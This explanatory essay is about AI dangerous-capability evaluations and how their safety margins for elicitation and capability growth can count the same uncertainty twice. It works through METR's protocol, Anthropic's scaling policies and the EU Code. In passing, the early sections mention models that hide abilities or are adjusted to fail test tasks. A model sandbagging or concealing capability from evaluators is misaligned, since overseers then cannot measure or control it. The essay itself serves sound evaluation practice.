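# Double counting the same uncertainty in AI evaluation safety margins

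## What the two margins cover and how one source enters both

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or carrying out long technical projects without supervision. They compare the results with a threshold, the level at which a safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Before the comparison, a careful evaluator raises the score by a safety margin, because the model may be capable of more than the test showed and because a decision based on the test has to hold for months while capabilities keep rising.

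Those two concerns often produce two separate margins. An *elicitation margin* allows for ability that the model did not show in the test but already has or could cheaply be given. A *growth margin* allows for capability gained between this test and the next, or by the end of the period a decision covers. One improvement can count toward both. Better software around a model, for example, gets more out of that model and is also part of how AI systems improve over time. An evaluator who multiplies the two margins together may count that software twice, and conclude that a model will cross a threshold when the evaluator's own estimates, with the software counted once, put it below.

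The evaluation literature has no settled name for this overlap and appears to have no standard procedure for removing it. But evaluation policies, elicitation experiments and measurement science contain material for building one.

### From a raw score to a comparison

METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced AI models for autonomous capabilities, gives three reasons to measure what a model could do with some further improvement, instead of testing it exactly as it stands. Someone may steal or download the model and modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many ways to get more out of it. A developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Accidents also lower scores. METR's examples include agent code that mistakenly cuts off the task instructions, and refusals that a little more training would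 remove.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods that range from carefully crafted prompts to external tools. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, also includes more computation per task, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

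*Scaffolding* is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the simplest scaffold METR built for an early set of experiments, the model could run system commands and Python code, one step after another. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second copy of it, trained on human ratings, picked one. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, small compared with its original training. It can greatly improve performance. With the simplest scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of METR's test tasks in its raw form and about 30% after OpenAI trained it further.

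In METR's example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, the evaluator adjusts a model's score for "additional scaling, elicitation or other factors" before comparing it with the threshold. The right adjustment depends on the decision the developer is making. A developer about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has to consider how outsiders might fine-tune the model, while one about to train a larger model has to know that the larger model will be safe to possess.

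Evaluators often report autonomous capability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR published one for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR gave the model 170 tasks with estimated human completion times, fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against task length, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

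They then projected OpenAI's past rate of progress about six months ahead and took a deliberately pessimistic percentile. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the measured value, though that factor also covers uncertainty in the measurement. METR judged that even 20 hours would not be enough for the catastrophic risks under study. The evaluators also tried other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than their own, and left the projection unchanged. The published calculation therefore has a multiplier for growth but no separate one for elicitation.

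Margins on a time horizon are naturally multipliers, because evaluators describe progress on it in doublings. METR's earlier scoring scheme also used multiples, sorting tasks into levels that each covered tasks four times as long as the level below.

### Three sources of extra capability

The capability that a test misses, or that arrives after it, can come from three places:

- *Unused techniques* are elicitation methods that existed at the test date but that the evaluators did not apply, or did not apply well.
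- *Later techniques* are elicitation methods that someone develops after the test date and applies to the same model.
- *Successor gains* are capability that comes from a newly trained model, with elicitation held fixed.

The elicitation margin usually covers ability that a test failed to bring out, and the growth margin usually covers capability gained between one test and the next. Techniques that existed but went unused in the test belong in the elicitation margin, and gains from successor models belong in the growth margin. Techniques invented after the test fit both. Suppose that four months after a test, somebody writes a scaffold that lets the tested model finish jobs 50% longer than before. The model's weights have not changed, so the gain fits the elicitation margin as ability the test missed. It also fits the growth margin, because the scaffold was invented after the test and raised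 capability before the next one.

Evaluators have good reason to include later techniques in an elicitation margin. METR does this when explaining its margin for improvements after training, which might come from "continued improvement by an AI developer before the next round of evaluation". Forecasters also have good reason to include them in a growth margin, since a forecast of how capable AI systems will be in six months should cover the scaffolds available by then.

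This source of uncertainty is real. Researchers have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release, according to *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately concealed abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that openly released models could become much more dangerous over time if scaffolding or training methods improved radically. A developer can hardly test in advance for everything the research community might develop. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. Leaving out the allowance for later techniques would therefore also be a mistake.

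### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictitious. An evaluator measures a time horizon of 5 hours. The threshold is 30 hours, and the decision covers the next six months. Over that period, the three sources correspond to the following multiples.

| Source | Factor | In the elicitation margin? | In the growth margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused techniques | 1.5 | yes | no |
| Later techniques | 1.6 | yes | yes |
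| Successor gains | 2.0 | no | yes |
| Product | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Suppose two teams supply the margins. The elicitation team estimates how much further people could push the current model by the next test, and gets 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. The forecasting team estimates how much the best systems will gain in six months from new models and new techniques together, and gets 1.6 × 2.0 = 3.2. Both estimates are correct. Someone then multiplies them to get 2.4 × 3.2 = 7.68, which turns the measured 5 hours into 38.4 hours. This is above the threshold, so the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

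Counting each source once gives 1.5 × 1.6 × 2.0 = 4.8, or 24 hours, which is below the threshold. The decision flips.

The stacked calculation counts the later techniques twice, as 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 instead of 1.6, so its result is 1.6 times too large (7.68 instead of 4.8). Neither team made a mistake in estimating its margin, so more careful estimates would not have prevented the error, which comes from multiplying the two margins together. To remove it, the evaluator takes the 1.6 out of one margin and leaves it in the other. An elicitation margin of 1.5 with a growth margin of 3.2 gives 4.8, and so does an elicitation margin of 2.4 with a growth margin of 2.0.

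With these factors, the double count changes the decision for any threshold between 24 and 38.4 hours. With or without it, a threshold of 20 hours would call for action and a threshold of 50 hours would not. The error therefore changes decisions in close cases, which are also where an evaluator relies most on the margins.

The example is simpler than practice in two ways, neither of which creates the double count. It treats each factor as a single known number, when real estimates are ranges. It also assumes that the factors can simply be multiplied together, so that a new scaffold helps the successor model as much as it helps the current one.

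### Naming a source twice and counting it twice

If the word "scaffolding" appears under both margins, a reviewer has reason to look further, but the repetition doesn't prove double counting. Under the elicitation margin, the word may mean scaffolds that already existed but that the evaluators did not try (the 1.5 in the example), while under the growth margin it may mean scaffolds that nobody has written yet (the 1.6). Both allowances are then legitimate. A policy may also mention scaffolding in two places but attach a number to it in only one. Under the EU Code, a safety margin should take account of both "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and "under-elicitation". On a plain reading, a new scaffold could fall under either phrase, but a developer who sets one overall margin for the two has not necessarily counted it twice.

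The reverse also happens and is harder to spot. A growth margin may come from a trend in measured scores, and its description may not mention scaffolding. If scaffolds improved along with the models over the period the trend covers, the margin still includes their contribution.

One can check for double counting by changing the estimate for a single source and seeing how much the total changes. If the total changes by a larger percentage than the source, it contains that source more than once. In the example, if the later techniques are worth 1.76 instead of 1.6, a 10% increase, a calculation that counts them once also rises by 10%, from 24 hours to 26.4. The stacked calculation rises by 21%, from 38.4 hours to about 46.5.

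### What the error costs

Delay is the most obvious harm. Under the EU Code, a developer that cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable must take steps such as holding back, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. If measured horizons in the example grow by 3.2x every six months, the stacked margin's surplus factor of 1.6 triggers those steps about 2.4 months early. METR recommends that developers who reach an early warning level often pause and build better tests before they adopt expensive measures against "risks that might not be present". A developer with an inflated margin does part of that work only because of its own arithmetic error.

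A team may also apply safeguards to the wrong model. In the example, the current model reaches 5 × 2.4 = 12 hours even with every unused and later technique applied to it. Only the successor brings the total near 30. A team that sees 38.4 hours without a breakdown might restrict access to the current model, when the successor still in training is the one that needs attention.

Distrust is harder to quantify. Engineers who discover that a margin counted the same uncertainty twice will probably start to discount margins informally, and they may keep doing so when a later margin is sound.

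Double counting is a poor way to be conservative, even though it errs in the safe direction and METR suggests very conservative thresholds for early evaluations. The extra margin equals the gain from later techniques, which is 60% in the example but might be 10% in a period when scaffolding barely improves. Its size therefore doesn't depend on how unsure the evaluators are. If they want extra room because the science is young, they can add it openly as a separate allowance and give a reason for its size.

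Too small a margin does worse damage than too large a margin because the damage can be harder to undo. A developer that held a model back unnecessarily can test it again and release it, but nobody can recall published weights. The EU Code includes harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can mark a systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues add that industries such as aviation and nuclear power learned safety step by step from their accidents, and that irreversible or global harm would make it impossible to learn this way.

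This affects how a reviewer should correct a double count. A reviewer who finds the later techniques in both margins and removes them from both gets a combined margin of 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, or 15 hours. With a threshold of 20 hours, that reviewer would approve a decision under which capability is on course to reach 24 hours.

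## Finding overlapping margins in evaluation policies

Double counts can be hard to find in a written policy because many allowances for untested capability are called something else. An allowance can be a multiplier on the score, a trigger set below the danger level, a generous rule for what counts as a pass, a date for the next test, or a clause in the definition of the danger. A reviewer should first mark everything in the policy that makes the developer act earlier than the raw score alone would require.

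Each marked passage then needs four answers:

- *Source:* does it allow for unused techniques, later techniques, successor gains, or a mixture?
- *Model:* does it concern the model that the evaluators tested, the same model after more training, or a successor?
- *Actor:* who would produce the extra capability? It could be the developer, a customer with access to fine-tuning, or a thief who has the weights.
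- *Period:* when does the allowance start, and when does it run out?

Two allowances overlap when they have something in common on all four points and both change the same comparison with a threshold. The last condition rules out many apparent overlaps. For example, a rule that requires a new test every six months and a margin for scaffolds written within six months both concern later techniques, but only the margin changes the comparison. The rule limits how long the margin has to last.

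The reviewer can also use the four answers to find the opposite fault, where a developer relies on one allowance to cover several sources of uncertainty, any of which could use it up alone. To check for this, the reviewer multiplies the allowances that each source might require and compares the product with the one the developer set.

### Anthropic's first policy, 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 1.0, September 2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed its Claude models at ASL-2 and promised to test for ASL-3, the level at which a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of replicating itself without human help.

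The main numerical allowance in version 1.0 is a 6x safety buffer in *effective compute*, a measure of model progress that counts better training methods as the equivalent amount of extra training computation. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger 6x below the level of real concern, and to run them every time effective compute grew 4x. If a model scores just under the trigger, its effective compute will have grown 4x by the next scheduled test and will still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the level of concern. The remaining 1.5x lets training continue while the evaluators work.

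Classified by source, the buffer looks like an allowance for growth in training, but growth measured in effective compute already includes some elicitation. Effective compute is roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements to "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques", so a better fine-tuning method raises it even if the developer buys no more hardware. How much elicitation the growth figure includes depends on how effective compute is measured. Anthropic's example of a measure was a model's prediction error on a set of test text, which a new scaffold would not change.

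The definition of the danger level also includes fine-tuning. A model counts as ASL-3 if it has the dangerous ability immediately, or if it could gain it through post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training here means fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompting, limited to the best techniques known to the company at the time. The clause therefore allows for known techniques that have not been used on the model, but not for later ones.

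Anthropic accounted for later techniques separately from the 4x rule by committing to tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company also justified its planned security measures partly by citing a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread once someone had invented better post-training methods. It said the size of such improvements was difficult to estimate and gave no figure.

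Fine-tuning appears in the unit of the buffer, in the danger level and in the timetable. The three-monthly test only sets a date, so only the buffer and the 1% clause could overlap. Whether they do depends on what the evaluators do. The policy required tests using elicitation techniques close to the company's best. If evaluators fine-tune the model first, the score already includes the gain, and the 1% clause needs no further allowance. If they skip the fine-tuning, lower the trigger to make up for it, and then treat part of the 6x as room for missed fine-tuning, they count the same gain twice. The policy's wording allows this mistake but doesn't show that Anthropic made it.

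### Allowances inside the scoring rules

An appendix to version 1.0 contains two more allowances that it doesn't call "buffers". Anthropic proposed to test autonomy on tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours, with five placeholder tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and reaches the warning level if it passes at least half of the tasks.

Anthropic gave an elicitation reason for the one-in-ten rule: a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. This allowance is large. If all tasks were equally hard and the tries independent, a model that succeeded on only 6.7% of tries would pass about half the tasks, whereas time horizons usually use a 50% success rate. An evaluator who uses the one-in-ten rule and then adds a margin because "a little fine-tuning would make this model more reliable" has probably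 counted the same improvement twice.

The second allowance is in the spending limit. Evaluators could spend about $1,000 on computation per try, and Anthropic wanted that budget raised to account for known elicitation improvements it had not yet put in place. Like the first, this is an allowance for unused techniques. Anthropic described the 50% pass mark as the way to implement the safety buffer, so a reviewer who listed the pass mark and the 6x as separate margins would create a double count that the policy does not contain.

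### Whether one buffer was spent three times

Anthropic relied on the 6x buffer in three passages of version 1.0. The buffer covers overshoot between tests. Together with fine-tuning during training, it is also meant to make up for the weakness of tests on a half-trained model, which may not yet have gone through slow or expensive fine-tuning stages. Finally, it supports the company's plan for a deployed model that turns out to be stronger than its tests showed. Anthropic would stop deploying the model to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses, but it expected the buffer to usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

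On a quick reading, this is the opposite of double counting, because three sources of uncertainty share one allowance. The arithmetic supports that reading for a model still in training. Overshoot can use a factor of 4 from the buffer of 6, which leaves 1.5 for everything else. If tests on the half-trained model miss ability worth 1.3x in effective compute, and an untried scaffold is worth another 1.4x (both numbers are invented), the total is 4 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 7.3, which exceeds the buffer.

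This reading is much weaker for a deployed model. If Anthropic tested the finished model at its full size, overshoot has used up none of the margin, and elicitation would have to fall short by a factor of 6 for the model to be at the danger level. The margin left for elicitation error shrinks towards 1.5 only if the company deployed a model that had grown since its last test. The worst cases also don't have to coincide, because the full factor of 4 applies only when the previous score was just below the trigger.

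The policy does not state how much of the 6x buffer covers overshoot and how much covers weak elicitation, so nobody could check whether the buffer was still sufficient after one of them had grown. Anthropic seems to have seen part of this problem. For higher safety levels, it suggested testing every 2x or using a more conservative buffer to account for the pace of new post-training and elicitation techniques. The buffer would then have to cover later techniques as well.

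Version 1.0 also treated a buffer that was too large, which is the result of a double count, as an error to fix. The correction came only after a test triggered and Anthropic paused training to study the risk. If the test turned out to be overly conservative, with an actual buffer above 6x, and the model was far from the next level, Anthropic would build new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

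### METR's single adjustment, 2024

METR arranged its example protocol differently. A developer chooses three things before it maps scores to safeguards: how much risk of catastrophe it accepts, how likely an AI agent with a given score is to cause one, and how to adjust the measured capability to get the capability that matters. METR describes this adjustment as a mapping to what the model could plausibly do if the developer scaled it up, or if somebody applied a certain number of months of elicitation effort.

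METR lists the actions an adjustment can serve: possessing the model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and building an improved version with, for example, 4x the effective compute. An evaluator who names the action has answered most of the four questions, because the action identifies the model, the people who could modify it and when they could do so.

In the worked example, a developer that wants to deploy the current model for six months needs only the factor of 2.4 for unused and later techniques, because that decision does not release the successor. A developer that wants to build and keep the successor needs the full 4.8. A developer that publishes the current model's weights can also leave out the successor, but it cannot reuse the 2.4, because the 1.6 included for later techniques covers only six months and outsiders can go on improving published weights for years.

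A team that uses a single adjustment can still double count uncertainty if it calculates that adjustment by multiplying overlapping estimates for scaling and elicitation. METR's arrangement makes the error easier to see because one owner has to explain what went into the figure.

METR also distinguishes unused techniques, which already exist but weren't tried, from later ones more clearly than most policy language does. If a team at a developer works for a month and cannot get much more out of a model, METR takes this as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple unused technique, or that general progress in the field may later make the model much easier to improve. A month of work reduces the first uncertainty but does little about the second, so a reviewer should expect the two allowances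 to shrink at different rates as testing improves.

METR suggested, as a very conservative starting point, that a model with a horizon below 1 hour is unlikely to pose a substantial risk (above 0.1%) of catastrophic harm under any of the listed actions, including a further scale-up of as much as 4x. The threshold therefore already allows for growth, and an evaluator who multiplied a model's score to account for a 4x scale-up before comparing it with 1 hour would count the scale-up twice. This threshold has little practical use for newer systems, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is already well above 1 hour, but the same error can occur with any threshold that includes room for growth.

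The other part is the confidence interval. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is below a threshold either repeats the tests until the 95% interval lies below the threshold or treats the model as above it. The interval covers random variation between runs, but not any of the three sources of extra capability. METR also objects to rules that count one success in several tries as a pass, because the results vary too much and because a model that manages routine tasks 10% of the time is very unlikely to complete dozens of them in a row. This is an argument against the one-in-ten rule in Anthropic's appendix, at least for autonomy. A reviewer who accepts it would replace the rule with an average success rate and move the allowance for easy improvements into the elicitation margin, where its size is visible.

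### Anthropic's second policy, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced the 6x buffer in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the old policy, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give the confident predictions this required, so it had used empirical observations and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps) or best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

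These admissions matter when one buffer has to cover several sources of uncertainty. Nobody had established the size of the buffer in at least one domain, and some evaluations definitely left techniques unused. Without knowing the buffer's size or the effect of the unused techniques, the company could not have calculated how much room remained or shown that it was counting anything twice.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 dropped the 6x buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. It replaced them with a requirement to match the effort expected from potential adversaries, and with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. Anthropic explained that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed.

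Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May 2025, shows the new structure in detail. A model needs a comprehensive assessment if either of two things has happened since the last one:

- Its effective compute, measured by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, has grown at least 4x.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

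The second trigger uses calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for the impact of those methods. The separation is cleaner than in version 1.0. Effective compute is now defined by the performance of a *pretrained* model, before fine-tuning, and the company planned to track it during pretraining. The second trigger now covers fine-tuning and scaffolding. A reviewer could assign gains from successor models to the first trigger and elicitation improvements to the second, with little counted under both.

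The same overlap appears in the assessment itself. Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so the claim already covers unsurprising advances. Footnote 6 adds headroom in case someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steals it, and brings it up to the threshold in the months after testing. This uncertainty comes from techniques that testers did not use or that appear later, applied to the current model by a moderately resourced outsider.

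The company also has to forecast what will happen before the next round of comprehensive testing. Footnote 7 lists two forecasts, one of how far widely available elicitation techniques may improve and one of how the model will perform on the same tasks when the next round begins. The second forecast already includes the first, because the next round's score will depend on the elicitation techniques available by then. Later techniques therefore appear in the headroom and in both forecasts, for roughly the same months.

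Multiplying all three together would be a serious error. With the factors from the worked example, the headroom is 2.4, the first forecast is 1.6, and the second is 3.2. Their product is about 12.3, which turns 5 hours into more than 61 instead of 24. This counts the factor of 1.6 for later techniques three times, so the result is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times too large.

Version 2.2 contains no such calculation, and the overlap is only in the list of topics. Anthropic called the forecasts informal estimates, described the underlying problems as open research questions, and said it hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them for risk judgments. It gave no number for the headroom either, and described these future effects as very difficult to estimate.

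A *checkpoint* also affects how much margin Anthropic needs. To rule out two thresholds for automated AI research, the company accepts evidence that a model cannot yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours. Doing such tasks is easier than fully automating an entry-level researcher's job, which is the lower of the two thresholds. The distance between the checkpoint and that threshold works as a margin, although Anthropic does not call it one. An evaluator who adds a full growth margin to the score and compares the result with the checkpoint has allowed for growth twice, unless the distance was meant to cover something else.

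Under the other provision, if a model is barely below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy may restrict further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards are ready. This reduces the growth that a growth margin has to cover and doesn't require an estimate of later techniques. A developer that uses the restriction should reduce the growth margin to match, because otherwise the margin still covers training that the developer has forbidden.

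### The EU Code and other developers' frameworks, 2025

The safety-margin clause of the EU Code names both later capability improvements and under-elicitation, and a new scaffold could fall under either because the first is defined by date and the second by cause. A developer can avoid double counting by limiting under-elicitation to the failure to use techniques that existed on the day of the test.

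The Code also has requirements for the test itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), its Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. METR's (2025) outline of a company framework, keyed to the Code, lists state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins" as separate items.

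Keeping the two separate makes sense because even excellent elicitation misses some capability. But it allows a double count that involves only one margin. Suppose a developer once found that thorough elicitation raised scores by a factor of 1.5 over a basic test, and adopted 1.5 as its standard allowance for under-elicitation. It then improves its tests to meet Appendix 3.2, so the new scores already include most of that gain. If the developer still multiplies by 1.5, it counts most of the gain twice, once in the measurement and once in the margin. A reviewer should therefore ask which test procedure an elicitation margin came from, and whether the evaluators still use that procedure.

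The preamble to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets developers use a method less advanced than the state of the art if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Such a test needs a larger margin for unused techniques, because its score includes less of their effect. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, may interpret the Code further. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters wrote that the Office should keep providing guidance on how to comply as circumstances change. Guidance on whether a later scaffold is a capability improvement or a case of under-elicitation would remove the ambiguity for all developers at once.

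The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation practices of eight developers, including OpenAI's for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Appendix 3.2. These practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 is similar to the one-in-ten rule and raises the same question of whether a later margin allows again for reliability already assumed in the scoring.

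The comparison helps with only part of an audit of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework. A list of elicitation methods shows what is in the score, but not whether the company has also lowered its thresholds, set aside room for later techniques, or chosen its test dates to allow for growth. To find that out, an auditor has to read the test report together with the wording of each framework in force on the date of the decision. A developer's use of good scaffolds does not by itself show whether it has double counted.

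### Anthropic's third policy, 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, 2026, still has no numerical buffer. The policy now centres on a series of Risk Reports, in which Anthropic presents its evidence about model capabilities and its safeguards and explains its overall judgment of the risk. Any multiplier for growth or elicitation would have to appear in those reports, so a reviewer who reads only the policy will find almost no margins to add up.

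The policy still sets the period an allowance must cover. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may have to last about seven months. The period is shorter for some models because Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A growth margin that assumed seven months of gains from a successor model would be too large if Anthropic will publish a new analysis with that successor.

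Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover elicitation by outsiders. For several capability levels, a developer should make a strong argument that theft of a model's weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and Anthropic includes modified weights among the things to guard against. This wording covers both elicitation techniques the developer did not use and techniques invented later, without separating them. An external reviewer who receives such an argument could ask the developer to address the two separately.

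The threshold for automated research is a special case because it concerns growth directly. One way to cross it is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic would consider this to have occurred if, among other conditions, it observed or *expected* twice the normal rate. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, for an effective scale-up of 9x, and a year at double the rate would bring about 81x (9 × 9). Multiplying 3 by 3 is legitimate because hardware and algorithms are separate inputs in the example. Adding a further growth margin to the result would be a mistake, because the word "expected" already brings the forecast into the threshold. An evaluator who projected the rate of progress upward before comparing it with the threshold would use the forecast twice.

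The 2026 policy removed version 1.0's 6x buffer, so a reviewer can calculate less and has to ask for more information. Several sources of uncertainty could use up that single figure, but because it was public, outsiders could check it against those sources, as in the calculation that left a factor of 1.5 after overshoot. Whether the change made double counting less likely depends on how the Risk Reports present their reasoning.

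### Who names which source

The table shows where each text addresses each source of uncertainty. Repeated entries for a source are places to check for numbers, but they do not prove a double count.

| Text | Unused techniques | Later techniques | Successor gains | Numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 1% clause; one-in-ten pass rule; spending limit; buffer, for deployed models | Three-monthly tests; security measures | 4x test interval inside the buffer | 6x buffer, 4x interval, 1% of training cost |
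| METR, example protocol (2024) | Elicitation before the test; adjustment | Adjustment, as months of elicitation effort | Adjustment, if the action is to build a new model | 4x scale-up inside the 1-hour bound |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Elicitation during the assessment; headroom | Six-month trigger; headroom; both forecasts | 4x trigger; forecast of the next score | Triggers only |
| EU Code (2025) | Appendix 3.2; "under-elicitation" | Either phrase of the margin clause, on a plain reading | "Capability improvements after the time of assessment" | No multiplier |
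| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report evidence; arguments about modified weights | Arguments about modified weights; new report every 3–6 months | Separate analyses of stronger models; research threshold | Double the rate of progress, for the research threshold |

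## Splitting possible extra capability into sources that are each counted once

A developer can list every source of uncertainty in its policy without stating how much of the margin each one takes up. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer's framework at only 25% for its explanation of how its capability assessments account for improvements made after training. They asked for more detail on which improvements the framework's "safety buffer" covers and which forecasts support the buffer's size.

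An evaluator can supply that detail by listing a sequence of situations, from the test to the last day the decision covers, with only one thing changing at each step. Each change gets a factor, and each factor goes into only one margin. This procedure appears to have no published standard. It relies on simple algebra, and the hours and factors below are invented unless they come from a named study.

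### Fixing the decision, the model, the date and the actors

The evaluator writes down the decision first, because it determines where the sequence ends. The description needs to specify which model the decision covers, until when, and who will hold the model, as in "The developer will train a successor and keep its weights on its own servers until 30 April." "Is the model safe?" is too vague because it specifies none of these.

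Some decisions concern a model alone, and others concern a model with its scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably tests rank models and model-scaffold pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. If a developer offers a model only inside its own product, the evaluator should include the fit between model and scaffold in the measurement. If customers can put the model in any scaffold, the decision has to cover the best one they could build. Under the EU Code text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assessments should include the system architecture, other software and computing resources that a developer can reasonably foresee.

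How much elicitation is enough depends on who or what could cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, separate misuse by people from harm that an AI system causes on its own. For misuse, evaluators have to get at least as much out of the model as a malicious user could. This may be possible if they can fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. For autonomous harm, there is no human user to match, so evaluators have to come close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done this. An elicitation factor for misuse can therefore be based on a stated level of skill and money for the malicious user, while one for autonomy is much more of a guess.

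### Changing one thing at a time

Let C(model, elicitation) be the capability, here a time horizon in hours, that a model reaches with a given level of elicitation. Call the tested model A and its successor B. Elicitation has three levels:

- e0 is what the evaluators used in the test.
- e1 is the best the named actors could do with techniques that existed on the test date.
- e2 is the best they could do with the techniques available by the end date.

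The future capability divided by the measured one is then

C(B, e2) / C(A, e0) = [C(A, e1) / C(A, e0)] × [C(A, e2) / C(A, e1)] × [C(B, e2) / C(A, e2)]

The three factors on the right are, in order, the gains from unused techniques, later techniques and the successor. In the running example they are 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0, which raise the horizon from 5 hours to 7.5, then 12, then 24.

C(A, e1) and C(A, e2) each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave the ratio on the left. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so no improvement is counted twice or left out. This is true whatever the factors are, even if scaffolding helps one model more than the other. The individual estimates can still be wrong.

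The formula also shows where the double count came from. The elicitation team counted capability up to C(A, e2), while the forecasting team counted from C(A, e1), so both included the difference between the two. The teams need to agree on a single point where the first estimate ends and the second begins.

Teams also need to measure time horizons the same way. If one team uses a 50% success rate and the other uses 80%, or if they allow different amounts of computation, the terms no longer cancel. Mismatched units can cause the same problem. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator can't enter that as a factor of 5 in a table of time horizons without first working out how 5 times the compute would change a horizon.

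In the last step, it is better to define the fixed elicitation, e2, as a rule, such as "the best these actors can do in a month with this budget", than as a single program. Each model then gets a scaffold fitted to it under that rule. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared three scaffolds on ten scenarios and found that proprietary models did best in their own developers' frameworks, so running B in a scaffold built for A may understate B. METR's early experiments show the opposite bias. METR put most of its effort into agents built on GPT-4, transferred the techniques to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and noted that equal effort on the weaker model might have narrowed the gap. In the formula, part of an elicitation gain would have ended up in the successor factor.

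The model has to stay the same in the first two steps. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of those experiments because it probably had a different base model, so nobody could have credited a better score to elicitation alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which makes it unclear whether the model is still the same. One solution is a cost limit, such as the 1% of training cost in Anthropic's first policy. Further training below the limit counts as elicitation of A, and anything above it produces a successor. It matters more that both teams use the same limit than exactly where it is set.

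### When better scaffolding helps the stronger model more

In the running example, a new scaffold is worth the same to both models. Often it won't be. Suppose there is only one change of scaffolding and one change of model, with these time horizons:

| | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding | Gain from scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 hours | 8 hours | 1.6 |
| New model | 10 hours | 20 hours | 2.0 |
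| Gain from the model | 2.0 | 2.5 | |

The true combined factor is 4.0 (20 hours ÷ 5 hours). An evaluator who measures both gains from the same starting point finds 1.6 for the scaffolding and 2.0 for the model. Multiplying them gives 3.2, or 16 hours. This leaves out the *interaction*, a further factor of 1.25 (4.0 ÷ 3.2) that appears only when the new scaffolding and the new model are used together.

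A more cautious evaluator might take the larger figure for each source, 2.0 for the scaffolding and 2.5 for the model. Multiplying them gives a factor of 5.0 and an estimate of 25 hours, which is too high because both figures already include the interaction. The first evaluator would miss a real crossing if the threshold were 18 hours, and the second would predict a crossing that won't happen if it were 22 hours.

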